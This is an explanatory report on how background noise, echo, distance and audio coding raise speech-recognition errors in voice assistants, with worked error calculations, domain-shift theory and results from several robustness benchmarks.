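# How Poor Input Degrades an AI System in Use: Voice Assistants in Noisy Places

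## How a voice assistant turns sound into action

A voice assistant is a computer system that answers spoken requests or acts on them, for example by setting a timer, playing a song or switching off a lamp. Phones, smart speakers, cars and headsets have voice assistants, and newer voice agents can also operate other software, for instance to book an appointment. Most of them depend on a speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into text (automatic speech recognition, or ASR).

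Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FFASR* that developers choose between recognisers largely by testing them on clear speech read into a nearby microphone. People then use the product in kitchens and cafés, where the sound is worse. Engineers call the inputs that a system receives in use its operating conditions. When these are poorer than the test recordings, performance falls, and three things need explaining: how much it falls, why, and what restores it.

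### One command, step by step

A person at the stove says the assistant's name and then "Turn off the kitchen light at ten". The extractor fan is running, and the device is on a shelf three metres away.

The microphone converts the sound at that shelf into a stream of numbers, 16,000 a second on an iPhone or Apple Watch according to Apple, and software cuts the stream into short frames that each describe the sound's spectrum. The software usually then does some cleaning. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete assistant that runs on a phone or tablet. At this stage, the assistant subtracts its own loudspeaker output, suppresses noise and evens out the volume.

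The rest of the chain stays idle until the assistant detects the wake word, the phrase that makes it start listening for a request. Apple splits this detection into stages to save power. A small neural network runs all the time and calculates the probability of 23 states for every frame: 21 for the sounds of the trigger phrase, one for silence and one for background. It passes on anything that might be the phrase. A larger model then re-examines the candidate, personal devices compare the voice with the owner's, and a final check analyzes the whole utterance. Background noise and words like "seriously" or "cereal" can still trigger the device. Noise can also mask the wake word, in which case the rest of the chain never receives the command.

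The next step is endpointing, which means deciding when the user has finished speaking. The usual cue is silence. The example settings in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* end the user's turn after 500 milliseconds without speech, and an adjustable threshold sets how loud a sound must be to count as speech. In a noisy kitchen, a television may keep the turn from ending if the threshold is low, but a high threshold may make the device miss a quiet "at ten" at the end of the sentence and switch the light off at once. OpenAI also offers a mode that estimates from the user's words whether they are done. Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. A pause marks a possible ending, a second model judges whether the sentence is complete, and the system checks that the transcript has stopped changing.

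The speech recogniser turns the sound into text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that in many current designs, the network predicts each piece of text from the sound and the text it has already produced, so it learns which word sequences are likely. This helps when a syllable is faint, but it also means the network can fill a gap with a plausible word that nobody said.

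A language model receives the transcript and works out what the user wants. If the request requires an action, the model issues a tool call, a structured instruction that other software can execute. Here the call would specify the kitchen light, the state "off" and the time 22:00. In the basic chain the model receives only text, so a barely audible word looks the same as a clear one. A speech synthesiser then reads out a confirmation, while the microphone stays open in case the user interrupts. On the three devices that Chen and colleagues measured, the median wait for the first sound of the reply ranged from 0.6 to about 1.1 seconds.

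### Models that take in audio directly

Early commercial systems mostly used this chain, according to *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026), while more recent ones increasingly feed the audio into a single model that produces speech. Skipping the transcript saves time and keeps information that a transcript discards, such as tone of voice. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a training application built both ways. The chained version uses Amazon Transcribe, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the synthesiser Amazon Polly in turn, while the other version uses one audio model, Nova Sonic 2. Its developers favoured the chain for reasoning and the single model for speed.

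OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes both designs and a hybrid, GPT-Live, in which one model handles the conversation and another handles reasoning and tool calls. The guide recommends the chain when developers need to be able to inspect each stage, for example to run a policy check on the transcript before the assistant acts.

A model that works directly from the raw sound can lose more accuracy in noise than a chain that passes a recogniser's transcript to a language model. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested four such direct models against chains built on the recogniser Whisper. Three of the four were compared with chains that used the same underlying language model, so that differences in reasoning would not distort the results. On clean speech, the chains matched or beat those three models at tasks where the words alone suffice. Billa then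 added the babble of several talkers, as strong as the speech itself. The best chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the tasks, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the best chain to 5.6 points behind.

Newer audio models have since replaced those in the test, the noise trials used synthetic voices, and much of the chain's advantage probably comes from Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. Still, the result shows that removing the transcript does not by itself protect against noise. Billa also found that two of the direct models formed the literal words internally and needed them to answer, so sound that obscures the words harms both designs.

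### What happens to the sound before it reaches the recogniser

Saini and colleagues write the signal at the microphone as a sum:

y(t) = (h ∗ s)(t) + Σ (hₖ ∗ nₖ)(t) + d(t)

Here s is the speech as it leaves the talker, each nₖ is a source of noise, and d is the hiss of the device's electronics. h and hₖ describe how the room changes a sound on its way to the device. The symbol ∗ (convolution) adds the delayed and weakened copies of a sound that arrive by different paths.

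Steady noise, such as the extractor fan, covers the weakest parts of speech first, often consonants. A sudden noise, such as a dropped pan, may wipe out one word and leave most of the sentence intact. Sudden noise is also harder to remove. Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues (2020) note in *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* that interference in homes is hard to compensate for because it is diverse, unpredictable and changeable. When other people are talking, the recogniser has to transcribe one voice and ignore the rest, but nothing in a single channel of audio shows which voice to transcribe.

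Reverberation is the smearing of speech by reflections from walls and furniture. Reflections that arrive within about 50 milliseconds help both people and recognisers, but later ones make speech harder to recognise because they overlap with the sounds that follow. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues report that a sound in a typical living room takes 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to fall by 60 decibels, a time known as RT60. A recogniser's frames are commonly tens of milliseconds long, so the reverberation from one vowel can extend across many of them.

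Distance makes all of this worse because the speech that travels straight from mouth to microphone loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the fan and the reflections stay roughly as loud. Engineers therefore treat far-field speech, which a microphone picks up from a metre or more away, as a separate problem from speech into a headset. *Treble10* (2025), a collection of simulated room recordings, attributes the difference both to distance and to the way sound reflects off walls and bends around furniture as it crosses a room.

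The equipment can also damage the sound. Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the microphone or its converter to represent. This flattens the tops of the waves, and turning the volume down afterwards does not restore them. Telephone audio commonly carries 8,000 samples a second, which leaves out everything above 4,000 hertz, although much of the energy of consonants lies between 2,000 and 8,000 hertz. Meta's *Voice Best Practices* lists compressed audio among the causes of poor recognition. The effects begin before the audio reaches the recogniser. Together AI, which hosts speech models, warns that speech detectors return lower probabilities on phone audio, and its sample settings for calls put the detection threshold at just 0.01.

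Finally, the assistant makes noise of its own. A smart speaker must detect its wake word even when a loudspeaker in the same case is playing loudly, a difficulty that *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection* (Sigtia, Clark and colleagues) singles out. The device has an exact copy of what it is playing, and echo cancellation uses that copy as a reference to subtract the playback from the microphone signal.

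### Measuring the noise

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power ÷ noise power)

At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong. At 20 dB the speech is 100 times stronger, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. Saini and colleagues measure the ratio of speech to noise at the microphone, and only while the person is speaking, because including pauses would lower it.

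*Measuring Speech Intelligibility and Hearing-Aid Benefit Using Everyday Conversational Sentences* (Miles, Beechey and colleagues, 2022) gives values for two people talking face to face, one metre apart, in real places. Its speech levels come from earlier measurements of conversation in noise.

| Place | Noise level (dB) | Speech level (dB) | SNR (dB) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-plan office | 58.0 | 63.4 | +5.4 | speech 3.5 times stronger |
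| Living room with television | 66.9 | 67.4 | +0.4 | about equal |
| Shopping-centre food court | 80.3 | 73.3 | −7.1 | noise 5 times stronger |

Saini and colleagues class signal-to-noise ratios of 14 dB and above as comfortable, 8 to 12 dB as effortful and −2 to 6 dB as adverse. On that scale, even the office is adverse. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* gives more favourable estimates, using +20, +10 and +4 dB as representative of daily life. Of these, +4 dB is the most common value for noisy conversation among older people with hearing loss. But these figures describe people in conversation, and a device on a shelf is usually further from the speaker. At three metres, the direct sound is 9.5 dB weaker than at one metre.

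A fan and a second talker of equal power give the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so a single SNR figure doesn't show which kind of noise is present. The formula that Saini and colleagues use also counts reverberation of the user's voice as speech, so an echoing room can have a high SNR.

People also speak louder in noise without meaning to, a reflex called the Lombard effect. According to *Vocal plasticity in harbour seal pups*, which also reviews the human evidence, the reflex begins at about 43 dB of background noise, and the voice then rises by 0.65 dB for each further decibel. The table shows a smaller rise, about 10 dB of voice for 22 dB of noise. By either figure, speaking louder offsets only part of the added noise.

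Noise changes the character of a person's voice as well as its volume. *Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language* reports changes in vowel resonance and length, with more lengthening in babble than in white noise. The effect is also stronger when people speak to a partner than when they speak alone, and it is unclear which of these is closer to talking to a smart speaker in a kitchen. This is a problem for tests that add noise to recordings from a quiet studio, because the person would have spoken differently in that noise.

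### Measuring the errors

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number the person said. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

If the recogniser turns "Turn off the kitchen light at ten" into "turn on the kitchen lights at ten", it has made two substitutions in seven words, a word error rate (WER) of 2 ÷ 7, or 28.6%. WER counts both errors equally, even though "on" for "off" reverses the command and "lights" for "light" makes no difference in a kitchen with one light.

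Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, give an example from a recorded talk. One recogniser dropped the "not" from a twelve-word sentence and had an error rate of 8.33%, while another kept it but added "uh, well" and had an error rate of 16.67%. Systems can also rank differently by total errors than by errors that change the meaning. Of two commercial systems they tested, the one with fewer errors overall (9.64% against 11.13%) had slightly more that changed the meaning (3.60% against 3.42%).

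The harmless share of the total error is less certain. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) estimates that 53 to 68% of the error remaining in its tests was harmless, using an automatic measure of similarity between sentences. Such measures call for some caution, since the two that Gu and colleagues checked matched human judgments on only 22% and 37% of the disputed passages. A more direct test of an assistant is whether it does what the user asked, such as turning off the right light at the right time.

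### Poor input and flawed training data

An assistant can also fail because of how it was built. If the training recordings include few speakers with a certain accent, the recogniser will make more errors on that accent, in quiet rooms as well as loud ones. Tabrej and colleagues treat such gaps separately from noise and reverberation. This report is about noise and reverberation, where the speaker and recogniser stay the same but the sound gets worse. Training still matters here, because a recogniser trained on noisy recordings is more robust to noise. Theory and experiment are needed to determine how much of the loss better training can remove, and how much no training can remove because the words are no longer in the signal.

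The benchmark by Saini and colleagues separates the effect of noisy rooms from that of accent. Fifteen people, thirteen of them non-native speakers of English, read sentences in an echo-free chamber, and the researchers then simulated how those recordings would sound in noisy furnished rooms. Every talker appears in every condition, so accent cannot explain a difference between conditions, and each recogniser's score on the clean recordings serves as its own baseline. Across the 15 leading systems, mean WER rose from 4.4% on the clean recordings to 10.1% in rooms with an SNR of at least 14 dB, 20.5% between 6 and 14 dB, and 41.3% at 6 dB or below. The gap between the best and worst of these systems grew from less than 2 percentage points on the clean recordings to nearly 30 in the noisiest rooms.

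## Why poor input raises errors: the theory

The rise in errors that Saini and colleagues measured in noisy rooms can have two causes. One is mismatch, where the recogniser was trained on one kind of sound and now receives another, so its rules for telling words apart no longer suit the input. The other is information loss, where noise has covered the parts of the sound that distinguished one word from another, so no rule can reliably tell from that recording which word was spoken.

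The best remedy depends on whether mismatch or information loss causes more of the errors. Developers can reduce mismatch by retraining the recogniser on noisy speech or by processing the sound to resemble its training data. Neither step reduces information loss, because that requires information the recording does not contain, such as the signal from a second microphone or the user's answer to a question.

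### A recogniser that knows two words

Suppose a device only has to distinguish "off" from "on", and its users say the two words equally often. It reduces each utterance to a single number, the feature. In a quiet room, the feature averages −1 for "off" and +1 for "on", and individual utterances follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve around those averages, with a spread, or standard deviation, of 0.5. The best rule is to choose "off" below a threshold of 0 and "on" above it.

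An utterance causes an error only if it lands on the wrong side of 0, which is at least 1 unit from its average. The standard deviation is 0.5, so that distance is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 standard deviations. In a normal curve, 2.3% of the area lies beyond that point, so the device gets 2.3% of words wrong.

Now someone turns on the extractor fan. The noise raises every feature by 0.8 and also adds random variation of its own, with a spread of 1. Independent variations combine through their squares:

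new spread = √(0.5² + 1²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.118

The averages are now −0.2 for "off" and 1.8 for "on", but the threshold is still at 0.

- "Off" averages 0.2 below the threshold. That is 0.2 ÷ 1.118 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations, so 42.9% of these utterances cross it.
- "On" averages 1.8 above the threshold. That is 1.8 ÷ 1.118 ≈ 1.61 standard deviations, so 5.4% cross it.

The overall error rate is the average of the two, about 24.1%.

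Engineers can refit the device by moving the threshold to 0.8, midway between the new averages. Each average is then 1 ÷ 1.118 ≈ 0.89 standard deviations from the threshold, and the error rate is about 18.6%. No other rule using this feature does better, because the device already picks the more likely word on each side of 0.8.

Refitting therefore removes about 5.6 percentage points of error, which were due to mismatch. The remaining 16.3 points, the rise from 2.3% to 18.6%, are due to information loss. The table gives the same calculation for each effect of the fan separately, with differences taken before rounding.

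| What the noise does | Error, old threshold | Error, refitted | Mismatch | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises features by 0.8 | 17.2% | 2.3% | 15.0 points | 0 |
| Adds a spread of 1 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 | 16.3 points |
| Both | 24.1% | 18.6% | 5.6 points | 16.3 points |

A pure offset can be fully repaired, but a pure increase in spread can't be repaired at all. The same offset also adds fewer errors once the features are blurred, because the misplaced threshold still causes many extra errors on "off" but now prevents a substantial number on "on".

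Real recognisers use many features, and noise alters them less evenly. Li, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Noise-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, derive what happens to a common type of feature, the logarithm of the sound energy in one band of frequencies. If we leave aside the room and the way the two sound waves happen to line up, the relation is:

noisy = clean + log(1 + exp(noise − clean))

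Noise raises the feature by only 0.04 dB when the speech in a band is 100 times stronger than the noise, and by 3 dB when the two have equal power. When the speech is 100 times weaker, the feature rises by 20 dB and is practically that of the noise alone. Two faint consonants that are 100 and 1,000 times weaker than the noise in their band differ by 10 dB in quiet, but by only about 0.04 dB with the fan on. That difference would still be detectable if the fan were perfectly steady and its level known, but a real fan fluctuates by far more. One fan can thus cause both kinds of loss, shifting some features by an amount that a recogniser can learn and making others too hard to distinguish from the noise.

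### Covariate shift, and why noise usually breaks it

Much of the theory of changed inputs assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the probability of each right answer y given the input x, P(y | x), stays the same. The two-word device would face covariate shift if more utterances were borderline, with features near 0, but any given feature value were still as likely to mean "on" as before.

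A standard remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Each example's weight is the frequency of its input in the new conditions divided by that input's frequency in the training data. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that these weights are the best for large samples when the model is too simple to fit the true relationship for every input.

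Noise usually breaks the assumption, because the same feature value can now indicate a different word. A feature value of 0.4 comes from "on" 96% of the time in the quiet room, but from "off" 65% of the time with the fan running. Reweighting cannot correct this, because nearly all the quiet examples at 0.4 are "on", however much weight they receive. The threshold stays at 0, and the device recovers none of the 5.6 points.

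Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explain when to expect covariate shift by asking whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. If the input causes the answer, a change in the inputs gives no reason to think the rule connecting them has changed. But often the answer causes the input. In their example, a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the handwritten image. Similarly, the word a speaker chooses produces the sound. Noise changes how words become recorded sound, and therefore what a given sound implies about the word spoken. Schölkopf and colleagues add that a rule may need refitting even under true covariate shift, because learning from limited data favours simple rules that fit well only where training examples were plentiful.

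The assumption that an input keeps the same meaning is more plausible if the input also describes the circumstances. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) studies low-cost air-quality sensors whose readings depend on both the pollution and the weather. The method assumes that a sensor responds in the same way whenever the pollution and weather are the same. If only the frequency of different weather conditions changes, the result is covariate shift. Background noise can be treated like the weather in this example. A recogniser that receives enough audio to gauge the noise of a fan can treat "0.4 with a fan" and "0.4 in silence" as different inputs, each with a stable meaning. But it can only learn what "0.4 with a fan" means if its training recordings include fans, which is a theoretical argument for training on noisy speech.

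Recordings without transcripts are a weaker guide. Suppose engineers know only that the device's average feature has risen from 0 to 0.8. If noise has added 0.8 to every value, the threshold should rise to 0.8. If the room is as quiet as before but users now say "on" 90% of the time, the threshold should fall to about −0.27. In this simple case, engineers could tell the two apart from the full pattern of values. In general, as Choi points out, changes in the inputs alone do not determine the correction. Engineers must also assume that some part of the process has stayed the same, and that assumption can fail. Choi's method helped on air-quality data arranged to satisfy the assumption. But when it was applied from spring data to autumn data, or from one year to the next, its prediction ranges missed the true value much more often than intended.

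### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do without the assumption of covariate shift. They prove an upper limit on the error of a classifier h that learned in one set of conditions, the source S, and now works in another, the target T. Here S is the quiet room and T the noisy one. The result covers choices between two answers, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

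ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m′] + λ

The two-word device gives a value for each term on the right.

- ε_S(h) is the error in the source conditions, here 2.3%. A test on clear speech measures this term and no other.
- ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) measures how different the two sets of recordings, U_S and U_T, look to the kind of rule in use. Take any two rules that the system could have learned, and compare how often they disagree in quiet with how often they disagree in noise. The term is the largest difference that any pair produces. Two thresholds disagree about the features that lie between them. Between −2.05 and 1.55 lie 92% of the quiet features but only 65% of the noisy ones, and no other pair gives a larger gap, so the term is 27 points.
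- The square root allows for estimating that difference from a limited sample. It shrinks as the number of recordings from each room, m′, grows, and it increases with d, a measure of how complex the available rules are. In the example we know the curves exactly, so this term is zero.
- λ is the error in quiet plus the error in noise for the single rule that makes this sum smallest. For the device that rule is a threshold of about 0.22, with errors of 3.4% and 21.6%, so λ is 25 points. Information loss enters the formula here, since no threshold gets below 18.6% in noise.

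The sum is about 54%. This is a correct upper limit, since the actual error is 24.1%, but it is useless for predicting this device's error because even tossing a coin would give an error of only 50%.

Ben-David and colleagues did not use the formula as a forecast either. They trained a classifier to separate praise from complaint in Amazon reviews of one type of product, then applied it to reviews of another. They note that they had far too little data for the formula to give meaningful numbers, but its second term was still useful. They approximated that term by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of reviews apart. The more easily it did so, the more errors the praise-or-complaint classifier made on the new product type. A speech team could do the same with kitchen recordings and test recordings, without transcribing any of them. The result would be a warning sign rather than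 a measure of the added errors, because a classifier can easily detect a faint hum that does the recogniser no harm.

The λ term is harder to estimate because it requires noisy recordings with correct transcripts, and a team with enough of those could train on them instead. Ben-David and colleagues judged λ negligible in their experiments on product reviews and left it out, since words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. The two-word device shows why a speech team cannot assume that λ is negligible for noisy speech.

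Ben-David and colleagues also prove a simpler limit, with one term for the change in the inputs and another for the change in how the inputs relate to the answer. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls the corresponding terms "covariate shift" and "posterior drift". Ben-David and colleagues expect the second term to be small in practice, but noise can make it large, as the feature value of 0.4 illustrates.

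The same theory can guide how to mix clean and noisy training data. Noisy recordings match the conditions of use but are scarce, while clean ones are plentiful. According to the formulas, it is best to blend the two when noisy examples are few, and to use only the noisy ones beyond a certain number, however many clean ones there are. In an illustration with values close to those of the review data, the switch came at about 3,130 examples from the target conditions. The number for speech would differ, and the calculation assumes that the team cares only about performance in noise.

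### What processing can restore

Denoising software can make a recording sound much clearer, so it is natural to think that it recovers lost words. The data processing inequality sets a limit on this. Let y be the word, x the recording and z the result of processing the recording. Then:

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The processed sound cannot contain more information about the word than the recording did.

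Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that the best possible classifier for the raw input makes no more errors than the best possible classifier for the processed input. This is because a classifier given the raw input could always do the processing itself as a first step. For the two-word device, no calculation on the noisy feature can bring the error below 18.6%.

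Denoising can still help a recogniser that falls short of the best possible one, as all real recognisers do. Subtracting 0.8 from every noisy feature while leaving the threshold at 0 reduces the error from 24.1% to 18.6%, exactly as moving the threshold would. Li and colleagues divide methods for handling noise into those that correct the features and those that adjust the model. Among the methods available in 2013, adjusting the model was usually more accurate but took much more computation.

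Processing can help even without a mismatch if training examples are scarce. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that estimates the average of each class from examples and assigns a new input to the nearer average. Suppose the two words are as well separated as in the quiet room, but the device records 1,000 numbers per utterance instead of one and has 100 examples of each word. Their formula gives an error of about 9.2%, because small mistakes in estimating 1,000 averages add up. Processing that cuts the 1,000 numbers to 100 while keeping everything that separates the words lowers the error to about 3.0%. With unlimited examples, the error would be 2.3% with or without processing.

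In practice, denoising rarely keeps all the information that distinguishes one word from another. It also adds its own distortions. *Bridging the Gap Between Monaural Speech Enhancement and Recognition* (2019) identifies these as a new source of mismatch, and according to *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024), they may harm even a recogniser trained on denoised speech.

The inequality applies only to what a system computes from that one recording, and a second microphone supplies another. If the fan's random variation is independent at the two microphones, averaging their features halves its variance, and the total spread becomes √(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.87. The refitted device's error rate then falls from 18.6% to 12.4%, or to 7.9% with four microphones. In practice, microphones a few centimetres apart pick up much the same fan noise, so averaging helps less. But each sound reaches them at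 slightly different times, which gives the system evidence of direction that a single microphone cannot provide. The playback copy used in echo cancellation is also an extra input.

Knowledge of language also provides information from outside the recording. In Li and colleagues' decision rule, the recogniser chooses the word sequence W with the largest product p(X | W) × P(W), where p(X | W) is how well the sound X fits those words and P(W) is how likely the words are before any sound arrives. Suppose the light is already on, which makes "off" nine times as likely as "on". The best threshold in fan noise then rises from 0.8 to about 2.17, and the overall error falls from 18.6% to 7.8%.

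When the sound is poor, a recogniser that takes into account how likely each request is makes fewer errors overall and concentrates them on unlikely requests. The device now mishears "off" only 1.7% of the time, but it mishears "on" as "off" 63% of the time.

### What only measurement can supply

In the two-word example, we could calculate both parts of the loss because we chose the curves. For real speech, nobody knows the full range of sounds each word can produce in each kind of noise, so nobody can calculate the lowest possible error rate. We therefore cannot use theory to work out how much of a real system's loss comes from mismatch and how much comes from information loss.

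If retraining on noisy recordings removes an error, information loss did not cause it. The errors that remain set an upper limit on those caused by information loss, since a better recogniser might remove more. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, provide suitable figures for 35 short commands. They trained networks of many sizes and designs, some on clean recordings and some on recordings with added noise. They then tested the networks at an SNR of 5 dB, using noise recordings that were not in the training set.

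The best network trained on clean speech had an error rate of 2.7% on clean commands and 15.0% on noisy ones. The best network trained on noisy speech, using the same type of features, had an error rate of 5.5% on the noisy commands. Training on noisy speech therefore removed 9.5 of the 12.3 percentage points that noise had added, or about three quarters, whereas refitting the two-word device removed only a quarter. With noise from an unrelated collection, training on noisy speech removed about two thirds. These fractions are rough because the best network may differ between comparisons, and they apply to isolated commands with artificially added noise. On clean commands from a different collection of speakers, training on noisy speech raised the error rate from 2.8% to 5.4%.

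Comparing systems on identical recordings also limits how much of the error information loss can explain. If any recogniser gets the words right, the recording still contained enough information to identify them. Information loss therefore cannot explain the wide gap between the best and worst systems in the benchmark by Saini and colleagues. Human listeners can serve as a similar comparison, and *Speech Recognition Front End Without Information Loss* (2013) cites studies in which noise did not affect their recognition of speech until the SNR fell below −2 dB.

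## Experiments that add noise and echo to clean recordings

Baranger and Maison added noise to recordings of spoken commands, and Saini and colleagues placed clean sentences in simulated rooms. Both teams knew what the speaker had said and how they had altered the sound, so experiments like these can show how many errors a known amount of noise or echo causes. This is hard to measure from a recording made in a real kitchen, where nobody controlled the fan, the speaker or the distance to the microphone.

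### How to make a noisy recording

Researchers start with a clean recording and a correct transcript. They choose a recording of noise, multiply it by a factor a, and add it to the speech:

y(t) = s(t) + a × n(t)

To reach a chosen SNR, the factor must be:

a = √[Pₛ ÷ (Pₙ × 10^(SNR ÷ 10))]

Here Pₛ and Pₙ are the average powers of the speech and the noise before mixing. If the two have equal power and the target is 10 dB, then a = √(1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.316. Multiplying the noise by 0.316 cuts its power to a tenth, because power is proportional to the square of the amplitude. For the same two recordings, the factor is 0.1 at 20 dB and 1 at 0 dB.

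The labelled SNR of such a mixture depends on how the researchers measure speech power. If half of a recording is pauses, the speech power averaged over the whole file is half the power while the person is talking, so a mixture labelled 10 dB has an SNR of 13 dB during the words. Two tests that use the same label can therefore differ by a few decibels. Saini and colleagues avoid the effect of pauses by measuring speech power only while the person is speaking.

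To add echo, researchers convolve the clean speech with a room's impulse response, the h in Saini and colleagues' formula. The impulse response describes how a single sharp click would reach the microphone, first directly and then repeatedly as it reflects off the walls and furniture. Researchers can measure the response in a real room or calculate it. A common calculation, the image-source method, treats each wall as a mirror, so each reflection behaves like sound from a mirror image of the speaker behind the wall. The farther away that image is, the later and fainter the reflection is.

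The recogniser transcribes both the clean and the degraded version of each recording. Subtracting the clean word error rate (WER) from the degraded WER gives the WER degradation. The speaker, the words and the microphone are the same in both versions, so the added noise or echo must have caused the difference. Repeating the test at several levels of noise or echo shows how errors increase with the level.

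### From damaged photographs to damaged speech

Speech researchers were adding noise to clean recordings by 2000, but the early tests used simple material, and many later ones covered only one kind of damage. Developers picked different tests, so their results were hard to compare. Researchers in computer vision had a similar problem. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths, to a standard set of test photographs. Developers could then compare how quickly their image classifiers got worse as the same pictures became more damaged.

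For *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), Shah, Solans and colleagues applied 114 perturbations to professional recordings of English audiobooks and talks and Spanish audiobooks. The perturbations include background noise from four collections, white noise, echo, measured and simulated room responses, filtering, and special effects such as changes of pitch. The researchers drew a noise at random for each clean recording and cut or repeated it to match the recording's length. They also included some unaltered recordings, among them accented speech, meetings and dinner parties.

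The harshest conditions, in which every recogniser does badly, would dominate a simple average of the WER degradation. Shah and colleagues therefore adjusted their scores for difficulty, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had done. They estimated each condition's difficulty, meaning how badly it damages the sound, with software that predicts how listeners would rate it, and divided the WER degradation by that estimate. Noise from one collection has a difficulty of 22.4 at its mildest setting and 92.2 at its harshest, so an extra error in the mildest noise counts about four times as much as one in the harshest.

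The resulting scores are useful for ranking recognisers, but they are not percentage points of WER. For example, when Canary, a recogniser from Nvidia, transcribed accented Spanish, its WER rose by 205 points, but its normalised score was 700.

OpenAI's Whisper large had the best average score for English, at 13.0. Canary came fifth with 17.5, although it ranked first at the time on the Open ASR Leaderboard, the main public ranking of speech recognisers, where Whisper large was tenth. Canary was also more accurate on the clean recordings, with a WER of 6.0% against Whisper large's 8.0%.

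| Condition (English) | Whisper large | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| White noise | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Echo and room acoustics | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Special effects | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| Filtering, resampling and gain | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Computer-generated speech | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Accents | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Meetings and parties, near microphone | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Meetings and parties, distant microphone | 40.9 | 45.7 |
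| Average | 13.0 | 17.5 |

More than half of the gap between the two averages comes from special effects and room acoustics, and only about 3% comes from noise. A developer would have had almost no reason to prefer Whisper for a noisy workshop with little echo, but its room acoustics score would have been a good reason to choose it for a tiled kitchen. Special effects hardly matter to a voice assistant, yet they have the same weight in the average as background noise.

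The recognisers predate 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one now. The more accurate models in the study were generally also more robust, but the results show that the best recogniser on clean speech is not necessarily the best on damaged speech. Robustness to everyday noise also did not carry over to deliberate attacks. When Shah and colleagues computed a disturbance to fool each model on each recording, WER rose by 53.6 points for Whisper large and 61.7 for Canary, but by only 31.1 for a Wav2Vec 2.0 model that performed much worse in ordinary noise.

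The noise in these tests was also mild by everyday standards. The paper's text lists the levels as 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, but its table of settings lists 0, 10, 20 and 30 dB. At 40 dB the noise is 10,000 times weaker than the speech. At most one of the four levels is as noisy as the open-plan office that Miles and colleagues measured. The small scores for background noise in the table therefore don't show that these recognisers would work well beside a television.

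### One kind of damage at a time

In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer systems, including several that companies sell for use in voice agents. The systems were Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1. Several of these, including both Gemini models, now have successors. The benchmark, WildASR, covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

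Part of the benchmark consists of clean recordings that the researchers damaged in one way at a time. Some of the recordings are of people reading aloud and others are of spontaneous conversation. The treatments were:

- reverberation, with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds
- distance, with the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker in a simulated room of fixed reverberation
- telephone coding, in a landline version (G.711) and a mobile version (GSM)
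- short stretches of noise between fragments of speech
- clipping, which flattened the top 40% of the signal's amplitude values

None of the treatments added noise during the speech, so the results cannot show how well these systems recognize speech over a fan or a television. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for English. The median and worst results come from the seven systems' individual scores.

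| Treatment | Read speech, average | Read speech, median system | Read speech, worst system | Conversation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 19.9% |
| Reverberation | 9.5% | 5.1% | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Distance | 15.8% | 6.5% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| Landline coding | 10.4% | 4.2% | 48.3% | 20.5% |
| Mobile coding | 5.2% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 22.9% |
| Noise between fragments | 6.7% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 87.6% |
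| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | 60.4% | 30.6% |

For read speech, a typical system's WER in this test rose by about 3 percentage points when the microphone was 4 to 16 metres away, which is further than most people stand from a smart speaker. The average WER nearly quadrupled at that distance because one system, Nova 2, had a WER of 71.0%, while the other six had between 5.1% and 8.9%. Nova 2 also raised the averages for reverberation and clipping, and Qwen2-Audio raised the one for landline coding.

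The loss is surprisingly small, probably in large part because the simulated rooms had no background noise. In a real room, the SNR falls as the speaker moves away from the microphone.

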